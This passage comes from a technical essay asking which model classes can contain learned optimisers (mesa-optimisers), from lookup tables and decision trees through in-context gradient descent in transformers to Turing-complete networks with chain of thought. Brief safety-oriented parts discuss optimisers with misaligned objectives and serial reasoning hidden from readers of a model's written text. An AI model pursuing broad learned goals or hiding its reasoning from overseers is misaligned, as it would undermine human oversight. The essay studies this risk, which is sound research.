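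People have built such tables for the end of the game. *Op1*, from the chess website Lichess, describes one that covers about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ eight-piece positions, all with a white and a black pawn facing each other on the same file. After compression, it takes up 63 tebibytes, or about 1.1 bits per position. At the same rate, a table for all of chess would need about 10³⁰ times as much storage.

The 2019 paper also argues that a neural network trained to play chess well, without a built-in search, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A footnote limits this claim to "reasonable computational constraints". The limit is needed because a large enough network could store the table instead.

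Building an endgame table requires a one-time search, which starts from checkmates and other known wins and works backwards, labelling each position according to what its successors allow. Later lookups reuse the results. But the Lichess table stores the distance to a checkmate or to a winning capture or promotion, not the best move. To choose a move in a won position, a program looks up every position one move away and picks the winning one with the shortest distance. The table alone isn't an optimiser, but combining it with this program makes one, because together they compare candidates by a stored score.

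For simpler games, the whole table fits on an ordinary disk. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, has about 4.53 × 10¹² positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed whether each is a win, a draw or a loss. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core, and the result fills 89.6 GB, less than a sixth of a bit per position.

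Böck achieved this by replacing rows with binary decision diagrams. A lookup in such a diagram tests one bit of the position at a time and follows a branch after each test. Different branches can lead to the same later test. Since 50 bits describe a position, a lookup in any one diagram needs at most 50 tests. Böck also wrote a tree search that uses the table to find the fastest win. It takes 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player can win from the empty board, compared with 128 seconds without the table.

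### Decision trees

An ordinary decision tree works in much the same way, except that its branches never rejoin. A prediction starts at the root, applies a test such as "is the area above 50?", follows the matching branch and repeats until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A tree of depth d makes at most d tests per prediction. It has at most 2^d leaves, because each level at most doubles the number of branches, so a tree of depth 20 can have up to 1,048,576 leaves.

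The tests in a decision tree find the leaf that matches the input, as with the index of a table. This resembles a search among the leaves, since each test in a balanced tree roughly halves the number remaining, but the tests do not find the leaf with the best score.

To run a best-of-several search, a tree would have to compare scores. If each test reads a single bit, the tree must be very large to do this. Suppose it has to decide whether one n-bit number, x, is greater than another, y. There are 2^n inputs of the form (z, z), in which the two numbers are equal. The correct answer is "no" for all of them, but each needs its own leaf.

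Suppose (z, z) and (w, w) reach the same leaf, with z greater than w. Then z and w agree on every bit the tree tests along that path, whether it tests them in x or in y. The mixed input (z, w) therefore follows the same path and gets the same answer, "no", which is wrong because z is greater than w. So all 2^n equal pairs need separate leaves.

For 32-bit numbers, this means at least 4,294,967,296 leaves, although each prediction takes at most 64 tests. A circuit can do the same job with 192 gates, six per bit. It works up from the lowest bit, taking its answer from the two numbers' bits where they differ and keeping its previous answer where they agree.

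Tests such as "is x above 50?" don't reduce the number of leaves needed, because the proof only requires each test to look at one of the two numbers. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) uses the same method, finding inputs that must all reach different leaves, for another simple function, which checks whether every one of several groups of bits contains at least one 1. With ten groups of ten bits, a tree needs at least ten billion leaves.

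The tree needs so many nodes because its branches never rejoin. If branches may rejoin, as in Böck's diagrams, a diagram can compare two numbers by testing their highest bits, moving on to the next pair if they agree and stopping if they differ. For 32-bit numbers, this takes fewer than 100 test nodes.

### Tests on combined features

The proof fails if a single test can use both numbers. With the test "Is x − y above zero?", a tree needs only two leaves to compare them. Trees with tests like this can contain a small search. Suppose a tree assigns a parcel to the nearest of four depots. The points closer to one depot than to another lie on one side of a straight line, so a single test on the address's coordinates can compare two depots. The tree compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and that winner with the fourth. This is a best-of-four search worth 2 bits, although the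 tree represents distance only through the lines between depots.

Larger searches of this kind quickly become impractical for a decision tree if the candidates can have any scores. Picking the best of k candidates takes k − 1 comparisons on every path, so the tree needs at least 2^(k−1) leaves. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) gives a bound of 8 leaves for four candidates, and therefore three levels. For 1,024 candidates, the bound is about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ leaves, whereas a circuit needs only 1,023 comparison units.

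Trees with combined tests can also return the exact solutions of constrained optimisation problems, which linear models can't do. For example, the minimum of x² − bx subject to x ≤ 1 is at x = b/2 when b ≤ 2 and at x = 1 otherwise. A tree with one test and a linear formula at each leaf gives this solution for every b.

Spacecraft engineers use a much larger version of this. In model predictive control, a controller plans its next several moves at each step by solving an optimisation problem, then carries out only the first. This controller is an optimiser. In the explicit form, engineers solve the problem beforehand for all states in some region. This gives a set of linear formulae, each valid in a part of the region with flat boundaries. A decision tree can find the right formula by testing which side of the boundaries the state is on.

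*Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (Silva and Silvestre, 2026) does this for a spacecraft approaching another in orbit. With plans 51 steps long, the stored control law takes less than 300 nanoseconds to evaluate and occupies 10.5 MB, less than six times the 1.85 MB needed for 16 steps. Engineers had generally expected such laws to become too large for long plans, because the only known upper bound on the number of pieces grows exponentially with the plan's length. This result is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a tree can't behave like a serious optimiser, although the tree only looks up what an earlier optimisation found.

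### Random forests and boosting

A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages their outputs or counts their votes. Boosting trains trees in sequence, and each new tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. A boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 6 has at most 64,000 leaves, and each prediction requires at most 6,000 tests and the addition of 1,000 numbers.

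Adding trees together can greatly reduce the number of leaves needed. For example, a sum of trees can compare two 32-bit numbers, x and y, using one tree per bit, each with a single test. Each tree for x returns its bit's place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) if the bit is 1 and zero otherwise. The trees for y return the same values with a minus sign. The sum is x − y, so x is larger exactly when the sum is positive. This takes 64 trees with 128 leaves in total, whereas a single tree would need more than four billion leaves. The class contains these sums of trees, though ordinary training might never find them.

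If every tree in the sum tests only one feature, the model's output is a function of x plus a function of y. The four values used against linear models, at (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0), prove that such a model can't return the larger of x and y, although the sign of such a sum can show which is larger. The trees also can't take one another's outputs as inputs, so an ensemble of small trees can't pass the winner of one comparison on to the next.

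A boosted model predicts by adding up corrections chosen during training. It can look like an optimiser because each tree is roughly a step of gradient descent on the training error. But the model never calculates an error or a gradient for a new input, and it can run the trees in any order, even though training had to build them in sequence.

### How much depends on the definition

Under the behavioural test, all three classes contain optimisers. The linear controller brings its system to the target from any starting state, and if a disturbance pushes the state back up to 5, the next step takes it to 1.91. A chess program with an endgame table wins from any won position the table covers, whatever the opponent plays. The stored spacecraft law guides the craft to the docking point despite bounded disturbances.

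The linear controller partly meets Flint's further criterion of retargetability, which the tic-tac-toe table fails. Lee gives the rule for a new target state as u = u₀ − K(x − x₀), where x₀ is the target and u₀ is the control that holds the system there. Changing x₀ and u₀ redirects the controller without making it less effective, provided some control can hold the system at the new target. Changing the weight on control effort relative to error is harder, because it requires solving the Riccati equation again.

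The claim that simple classes cannot contain optimisers therefore depends on the structural definition, and even then it needs exceptions for stacks of linear layers and for trees that compare candidates. The impossibility proofs don't depend on how one defines an optimiser, because they concern which outputs a model can produce. They show that a linear model cannot return a maximum, and that a tree that tests one number at a time needs at least four billion leaves to compare two 32-bit numbers.

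A model that does no search can still be unsafe, because it can reproduce the choices of a system that does. If someone filled a table with the moves of a program pursuing a harmful goal, the table would make the same harmful moves on every input it covered, but it could not compute new moves towards that goal for other inputs. The spacecraft law is limited in the same way, and Silva and Silvestre have to assume that the craft never leaves the region for which they computed it. A controller that solves its optimisation problem on board could at least try to compute a new plan from outside that region.

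## Feed-forward networks of fixed depth, from small networks to transformers

Decision trees become enormous when they compare many candidates, because their branches can't share results. Neural networks avoid this problem because every neuron in a layer can read the results of the layer before. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a feed-forward network, information passes through the layers once, so the number of sequential steps is the same for every input.

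### The smallest network that can choose

ReLU supplies the comparison that linear models lack:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

For 3 and 5, this gives 3 + 2 = 5, and for 5 and 3 it gives 5 + 0 = 5. If every signal has to pass through a neuron, the network also needs two neurons to carry the value of a forward, since a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). That makes three neurons in one hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

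Two neurons aren't enough to compute the maximum of a and b. Each neuron creases the output along one line, and the maximum has a crease only where a = b. Cancelling a crease anywhere else would take both neurons, leaving none to make the crease at a = b, so both would have to crease the output there. The output would then depend only on b − a, so it would stay the same when both numbers rose by the same amount, but the maximum would rise.

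A search has to return the winning candidate as well as its score. Suppose the scores a and b are whole numbers, and the candidates u and v are numbers between 0 and 1. One layer can compute g = ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(b − a − 1), which is 1 if b is larger and 0 otherwise. The next layer outputs ReLU(u − g) + ReLU(v + g − 1), which is u when g is 0 and v when g is 1. This takes six neurons, including two that carry u and v through the first layer. If the scores can differ by less than 1, the output for a near-tie may match neither candidate, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its inputs.

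A network of six neurons can therefore pick the better of two candidates if their scores are weighted sums of the inputs. This is only one bit of optimisation, but it means small size alone doesn't rule out search.

### How many candidates fit in one pass

A network can find the largest of many numbers with a knockout tournament. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) notes that each round takes one hidden layer, so 1,024 numbers take ten layers. ReLU networks can find the maximum exactly with fewer layers, contrary to an earlier conjecture. According to Myrisiotis's *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026), two hidden layers are enough for up to 12 numbers, while a tournament of 12 takes four. For six numbers, Myrisiotis gives a network with 17 neurons in the first layer and 41 in the second.

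A ReLU network needs more width to compute the maximum of its inputs in fewer layers. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that the network has to handle every pair of inputs, because either one can overtake the other as the largest. If the first layer is too narrow to handle every pair, later layers have to handle the rest.

Scoring the candidates usually takes more computation than comparing them. Suppose a network has 20 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and scoring one candidate takes 10 neurons in each of five layers. The network can score 100 candidates side by side in its first five layers. Choosing the best then takes seven rounds of comparisons at two layers each, for a total of 19 layers. Picking the best of 100 is about 6.6 bits of optimisation. Even if comparisons took no neurons and all 20,000 did scoring, the network could score only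 400 candidates. Picking the best of those would be about 8.6 bits, and doubling the network's width would add only one more.

This limit assumes that the network scores each candidate separately. It can search far more candidates if they share parts. Suppose a route passes through ten rows of ten junctions, and every junction connects to all ten in the next row. There are ten billion routes, but the network only needs to keep the length of the shortest route to each junction. Finding the length of the shortest route overall takes 819 comparisons in 40 layers.

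Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can choose among many candidates in a single layer. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens (usually words or parts of words), each stored as a list of numbers. In a self-attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies a token's query by every key to get scores, uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. Softmax gives most of the weight to the highest score if it is far enough ahead of the others. If the best candidate leads 1,000 others by one point, multiplying all the scores by 10 gives it about 96% of the weight, and multiplying them by 20 gives it more than 99.999%.

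Attention often only looks up tokens that match the query, like finding a row in a table. It becomes part of an optimiser when its scores measure how good each candidate output would be.

### Universal approximation

By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, including continuous functions normally computed by search. This doesn't settle whether neural networks contain optimisers, because the theorem concerns only outputs, whereas *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser by the algorithm it runs.

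The earlier constrained problem, minimising x² − bx with x no greater than 1, illustrates the difference. Its solution is the smaller of b/2 and 1, which a network with a single ReLU neuron can compute exactly as 1 − ReLU(1 − b/2). The network returns the best x for every b without evaluating any candidates.

A network with one hidden layer can do very little search, however wide it is. It can compare scores that are weighted sums of its inputs, but it can't compute more complicated scores in one layer and compare them in another. It can still approximate the output of a much deeper search, though this may take an enormous number of neurons, just as a lookup table may need an enormous number of rows.

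### A gradient step in one attention layer

The strongest argument that small networks contain optimisers comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one linear self-attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on those examples. A linear self-attention layer omits softmax and uses the raw attention scores as weights.

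Suppose the input contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for y when x = 3. We want to fit y = wx by minimising the squared loss ½Σ(wx − y)². Starting from w = 0, the errors are −2 and −4, so the slope of the loss is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w to 1, and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. The best value of w is 2, which would give 6. (The paper averages the loss over the examples, so the same step has a rate of 0.2 in its notation.)

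The attention layer gets the same answer without storing w. It uses the x of each example as the key, the y as the value, and 3 as the query. Multiplying the query by the keys gives scores of 3 and 6. The layer then multiplies each score by the matching value and adds the products, which gives (3 × 2) + (6 × 4) = 30, and scales this by 0.1 to get 3.

A network with more layers can take more steps. The first layer also subtracts its predictions from the y values of the examples, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A third layer raises it to 5.25, so each layer halves the remaining distance to 6.

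A single layer is borderline under the structural definition, as any single gradient step is. Its objective isn't unique, because at w = 0 the squared loss has the same slope as −Σwxy, which has no minimum. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives ordinary linear attention from this second objective. The two objectives lead to different results only when there are more layers. Repeated steps on −Σwxy would give predictions of 3, 6, 9 and so on, whereas the stack above approaches 6 and stays there. A stack of layers that keeps reducing the same error is much more clearly an optimiser than a single layer.

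### What trained transformers did

This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues stress this distinction in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023).

The 2022 experiments tested it on random linear problems, mostly with ten examples and ten input variables. Each training task was new, so the models couldn't memorise answers. On 10,000 further tasks, a trained one-layer model made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate. After correcting for scale, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones and found no increase in loss. This is good evidence that the trained and constructed weights implement the same algorithm, rather than merely producing similar answers.

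The trained layer and the gradient step also lost accuracy together when the inputs exceeded their training range. A learning rate that suits inputs of one size can be far too high for larger ones. If every number in the example above were ten times larger, the same step would move w to 100 instead of 1.

Theoretical work has since explained the one-layer result. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear self-attention layer can do no better on this kind of task than implement one step of gradient descent. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues found that the best such layer takes a preconditioned step, which rescales the gradient to allow for differences between directions.

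Models with two or five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. They closely matched GD++, von Oswald and colleagues' variant of gradient descent, which also transforms the inputs at each step so that one learning rate suits every direction better. When the x and y of each example were in separate tokens, a two-layer model with softmax used its first layer to copy them into the same token, and then matched only one gradient step.

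One weakness of these experiments is that the training tasks were regression problems, which makes models more likely to learn a regression algorithm. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained models only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each sequence came from a system that evolved by its own randomly chosen rule, so a model had to work out the rule from the items it had seen so far. They hypothesised that it would do this by reducing the squared error of its predictions for the earlier items.

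Single linear layers again learned an almost exact gradient step. In deeper linear models, replacing the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) with 16 numbers barely reduced accuracy. As sequences grew longer, the error of standard transformers with three or seven layers fell almost exactly as it did for three or seven steps of the proposed optimiser. The researchers had tuned that optimiser to perform as well as possible, not to match the transformers.

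The researchers also tried to read intermediate results from the models' layers, because two systems can have matching error curves without running the same algorithm. Estimates of the next item improved with depth, as gradual optimisation would predict. This explanation fitted better than the alternative that the models found the most similar earlier item and copied what came next, because that method gets much worse as the number of variables grows. The evidence is strongest for single linear layers. The researchers found the 16-number summary of the deeper models hard to interpret as an optimiser, and they describe the setting as a toy model.

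Later work extends the idea beyond fitting straight lines. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which replaces simple products between inputs with a more flexible measure of similarity. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) applies the idea to logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

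### Whether language models do the same

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that these results are weak evidence about real language models, because showing that some transformer can run gradient descent on a chosen task doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces one that does. They also point out that, at the size of Meta's LLaMa model, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices contain far fewer zeros.

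The argument from zeros is weak, because only the product of the key and query matrices has to match the construction. Rotating both matrices in the same way leaves their product unchanged but can make about half of their entries nonzero. The other half stay zero only because the construction keeps x and y in separate parts of each token, which a real model doesn't have to do.

Their argument from order is better. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples, so the order doesn't matter, but language models often give different answers when the examples are reordered. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but not with a stack of gradient-like layers in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), two such layers with a learning rate of 0.1 predict 5.70 for x = 3. If the examples are swapped,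 they predict 5.64.

Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning in LLaMa-7B with gradient descent on the model's own weights, and found that the two changed its outputs differently. This is evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning, though the researchers call the equivalence an open hypothesis. The comparison doesn't test whether the model optimises something else internally, such as a small temporary model of the examples.

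*When Context Sticks* (2026) lists other explanations of in-context learning: implicit Bayesian inference; attention heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it; and "function vectors", compact representations of a task that a few heads pass on. Copying a match or passing on a task representation doesn't require comparing candidates by an objective. If these mechanisms explain most in-context learning in language models, then in-context learning is weak evidence that such models contain optimisers.

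### Layers that optimise by design

Developers can also build the optimiser into the network. In MesaNet, a language model developed mainly at Google, each Mesa layer fits a linear model to the text so far at every token, minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, such a layer would find w = 2 directly in the two-example problem and predict 6.

The layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which chooses each step so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. With 128 numbers per key, as in the larger models, it would reach the exact solution in at most 128 steps if there were no rounding errors. Von Oswald and colleagues used 30 steps in most experiments. Letting each layer stop when its answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine steps without hurting performance.

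They trained versions with up to one billion parameters. On average, the largest model predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size, and better than most other recurrent models (models that update a fixed-size memory as they read). It was worse than the transformer at recalling information from its input, with an average score of 41.8 against 52.3. It also needed more computation per token than other recurrent models, roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

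Every model in a class of MesaNets runs an optimisation process unless its developers set the number of steps to zero. Training still determines what that process optimises, because it sets the keys, the values and the strength of the penalty. The developers found that the resulting optimisation problems differed widely between heads, and that in almost every layer one or two heads needed more steps as the text got longer.

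### A narrow objective

A network that fits a line to the examples in its input meets the structural definition of an optimiser, at least with several layers, but it isn't the kind that usually worries people. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world. The regression layers search only over the weights of a small temporary model, and score those weights only by how well they fit the data in the input. The score doesn't depend on what happens after the network gives its answer, so the search doesn't favour predictions for their effects on people.

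Even so, such an optimiser can have a slightly wrong objective. The sequence models in the 2023 study learned to treat each item as the target to be predicted from the one before it. When von Oswald and colleagues then gave them regression examples in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the models still fitted every consecutive pair, including the meaningless pair (y₁, x₂). For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), this adds a false example, (2, 2). The best fit to all three is w = 14/9, which would give a prediction of 4.67 instead of 6 for x = 3. The optimiser still worked on the new task, but its learned objective no longer matched that task. Training a single extra token to separate the examples greatly reduced the problem.

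The consequences would be more serious if a network applied the same kind of search to plans and scored them by their effects on the world. This would require a model of the world good enough to predict what each plan would do, which fitting a line does not. Evidence that transformers can run a few gradient steps is therefore only weak evidence that they contain an optimiser with broad goals.

### What fixed depth rules out

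Fixed depth limits which problems a transformer can solve exactly. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that the fixed-depth circuits of TC⁰ can do everything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, provided each number in the transformer has at most a few times log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. Intuitively, such a circuit can add up many short numbers in a fixed number of steps, and each attention layer needs only a fixed number of these sums. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to much higher precision than any practical system uses.

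Linear programming is complete for P, so a fixed-depth transformer can't solve it exactly for every input size unless TC0 equals P. Merrill and Sabharwal list other tasks, including satisfiability and a general form of AI planning, that such transformers can't solve perfectly if the relevant complexity classes differ. The bound covers a single pass through the network, so it doesn't apply to a model that takes its own earlier output as input.

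Even if TC0 is smaller than P, as most researchers believe, the bound only shows that any given transformer fails on some sufficiently large problems. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their results don't rule out transformers solving hard problems when n is small.

For example, a network can check all 1,024 assignments of a ten-variable satisfiability problem in parallel, then combine the results to determine whether any assignment works. Each new variable doubles the width needed, so a network of fixed size can run a complete search only up to a certain number of variables.

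TC0 also allows search on long inputs. A circuit of polynomial size can score every pair of tokens, or every group of three, if the scoring is simple enough. An input of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and picking the best is about 19 bits of optimisation. The bound mainly excludes exact solutions that need many dependent steps, and an optimiser doesn't have to find those. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of these results, a central challenge for the field is relating such worst-case theory to the behaviour of trained models.

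### Depth that grows with the input

Transformers can solve more problems if they gain a few layers as the input grows. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log n times, where n is the input length, can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. This is the maze problem in another form, and under standard assumptions no fixed-depth transformer can solve it for inputs of every size. Logarithmic depth is enough because each round can join short paths into paths twice as long, so the model covers paths of up to one step, then two, four and eight.

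By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, about the number of cells in an 11 by 11 maze, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. Every two extra layers double the number of points. Increasing width is much less efficient, because without extra depth the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of points.

These numbers assume suitable weights, which training may not find. They also apply only to deciding whether a route exists. To act as an optimiser, the model would have to compare routes, for instance by recording in each round the shortest distance found between each pair of points.

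Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a different task, recognising regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check by reading a string once. On hard examples, the depth that transformers needed for successful training grew with the logarithm of the string's length, as the theory predicted. In theory, 32 layers can handle strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers can handle up to about 440,000. A transformer can reach these depths without extra parameters by repeating a block with the same weights.

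## Networks with loops, memory or a scratchpad, and Turing completeness

The limits on fixed-depth networks apply to a single pass, so a network can exceed them if the results of one pass feed into the next. Recurrent networks feed their state back in at every step, and looped networks apply the same block of layers several times. Other models write to an external memory and read it later. Language models can write intermediate text, known as a scratchpad or chain of thought, and reread it before they answer.

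A loop lets a tiny network run a long search. The earlier six-neuron network picks the better of two candidates. With two more neurons, it can also output the winner's score, if scores are whole numbers from zero upwards. If a loop feeds the winner and its score back in with a new candidate each round, the same eight neurons pick the best of 1,024 candidates in 1,023 rounds. A knockout tournament takes only ten rounds but needs thousands of neurons.

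Suppose a language model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens before it answers. Its longest chain of computation passes through 100 × 10,000 = 1 million layers, compared with 100 if it answers immediately. This chain has to go through the written text, because later passes can use the result of an earlier layer only in layers above it. The token just written is the only route from the last layer back to the first, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it carries at most 16.6 bits per pass.

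*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also contrasts a transformer's vast parallel computation with the limited serial computation it can do without a chain of thought. To run a search with thousands of steps, each depending on the last, a transformer would have to record its progress in the text, though a person might not be able to follow what it wrote.

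### Recurrent networks with exact fractions

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. The table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. A class of models is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, it includes a model that computes the same outputs.

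In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that finite recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. The simulation takes time proportional to the machine's running time, and about 1,000 neurons are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program it receives as input. The full version of the proof appeared in 1995.

The construction treats the tape as two stacks, one on each side of the head, and stores each stack as a single fraction. For a stack of bits, we can write the fraction in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To read the top bit, a neuron multiplies the fraction by 4, subtracts 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, which gives 1. To remove that bit, the network computes 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, which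 encodes the remaining 0. Dividing by 4 and adding 3/4 puts the 1 back.

This depends on exact arithmetic. Each bit on the stack takes two binary digits, so a 32-bit number can hold a stack of only 16 bits. If the network rounds its values to a fixed precision, it has a finite number of possible states and is no longer Turing-complete.

### Transformers that reread their own text

According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved in 2021 that transformers with hard attention and arbitrary precision are also Turing-complete. Hard attention, unlike softmax, puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token.

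According to other papers, the same proof needs only about log n bits of precision for n tokens. The discrepancy seems to come from how precision is counted. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classifies any construction that uses the fraction 1/i at position i as needing logarithmic precision, even if the paper that introduced the construction never bounded the rounding error.

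In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token can record the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To simulate the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the head's current cell, then looks up the last symbol written there.

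Attention computes averages instead of sums, so cell 3 appears as 3/6 after six tokens but as 3/10 after ten, and a direct comparison would not recognise them as the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with 1 divided by the number of tokens, giving (3/6, 1/6) and (3/10, 1/10). These pairs point in the same direction, and layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers, makes them identical. The model can then match cells by their numbers however much text it has written.

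Such transformers gain little if the number of tokens is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. They can recognise every regular language with about n tokens, and can decide exactly the problems in P with polynomially many. These problems include linear programming, which a single pass can't solve at every size unless TC0 equals P. The lower bounds assume hard attention that averages over ties, a mask that hides the current token from itself, and a slightly generalised layer normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer probably takes too much compute to be practical.

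*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result with numbers of fixed precision. In its construction, the list of numbers for each token grows with log n, and T tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit of about T gates. Finding the largest of 1,024 32-bit scores takes about 296,000 gates, because each of the 1,023 comparisons needs 192 gates, plus 97 to pass on the larger score. A practical model would write far fewer tokens than one per gate, since a single pass can compare many scores at once.

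Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks that researchers believe are inherently sequential, such as repeated squaring. Shallow models succeeded when they produced intermediate steps, but without those steps, models either needed great depth or failed. This is evidence that training can find step-by-step procedures, at least on synthetic tasks where the training data include the steps.

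There is also no point at which more tokens stop helping. Le and colleagues proved that, for any reasonable budget of at least n tokens, raising the budget to a slightly higher power lets transformers solve strictly more problems. For example, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with about n. Unlike the claims about TC0, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

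Most of these theorems fix the number of tokens in advance. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* points out that a model able to simulate every Turing machine must instead keep generating tokens until it produces a stopping token, because nobody can calculate in general how long a program will run.

### What has to grow with the problem

Two papers from 2025 removed some of the less realistic assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from hard attention to softmax. Its transformers keep count of the tokens written so far and use these counts to simulate a counter machine, a Turing-complete device that stores whole numbers instead of a tape. For arbitrary inputs, the transformer also needs information about the distances between tokens. Without it, the programs the paper uses to describe such transformers can't even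 recognise palindromes. The paper also proves that an idealised learner, trained on long enough examples, would find a model that works at every length.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, fixed the number of parameters and their precision, and let only the context window (the text available to the model) grow. Their model uses the window as a queue, reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the end. The window has to be only about as long as the memory the computation needs, even if the computation takes many more steps than that.

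This suits search well, because a model that tries every assignment of a 30-variable satisfiability problem only has to store the formula and the current assignment, not the other 1.07 billion. The method is slow, though, because the model has to copy the whole tape to change one cell. A computation of a million steps on 1,000 cells would take on the order of a billion tokens.

Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that proofs like these do not show that any single deployed transformer is Turing-complete. Each proof lets some part of the model grow with the problem, but a real model has a fixed context window and fixed precision. The table includes Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks for comparison.

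| Result | Attention | What grows with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | None | Precision |
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Window and precision |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard, averaging ties | Window and precision |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Window and numbers per token |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Window and precision |
| Li and Wang | Hard, averaging ties | Window |

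What a fixed model can compute depends on how the system handles text that no longer fits in the context window. Cui and colleagues prove that if the system replaces old text with a short summary, it has only a constant amount of memory, so it can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are the same. If it instead slides the window along the text and adds each new token at the end, it can compute whatever a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the length of the input. If it has a memory that it can freely read and write, it can be Turing-complete.

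Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. This is compatible with Li and Wang's result, because Li and Wang adjust how the model encodes positions as the window grows. Qiao and colleagues keep the encoding fixed, so at finite precision it eventually repeats.

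They also proved that a transformer in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools is Turing-complete. In their experiments, language models solved arithmetic expressions either in one response or in a loop, where the model chose and computed one operation at a time and a tool wrote the result back. On expressions with 30 operations, the loop raised the accuracy of three models by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each extra step was another chance for error.

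### Why a universal class contains optimisers

A class that contains every program for a universal machine must contain optimisers, because some of those programs perform a search. One example is the 2,400-bit maze solver in Python. Any universal machine can run a Python interpreter, so it can run the maze solver too. If the interpreter is c bits long on that machine, the interpreter and maze solver together take about c + 2,400 bits.

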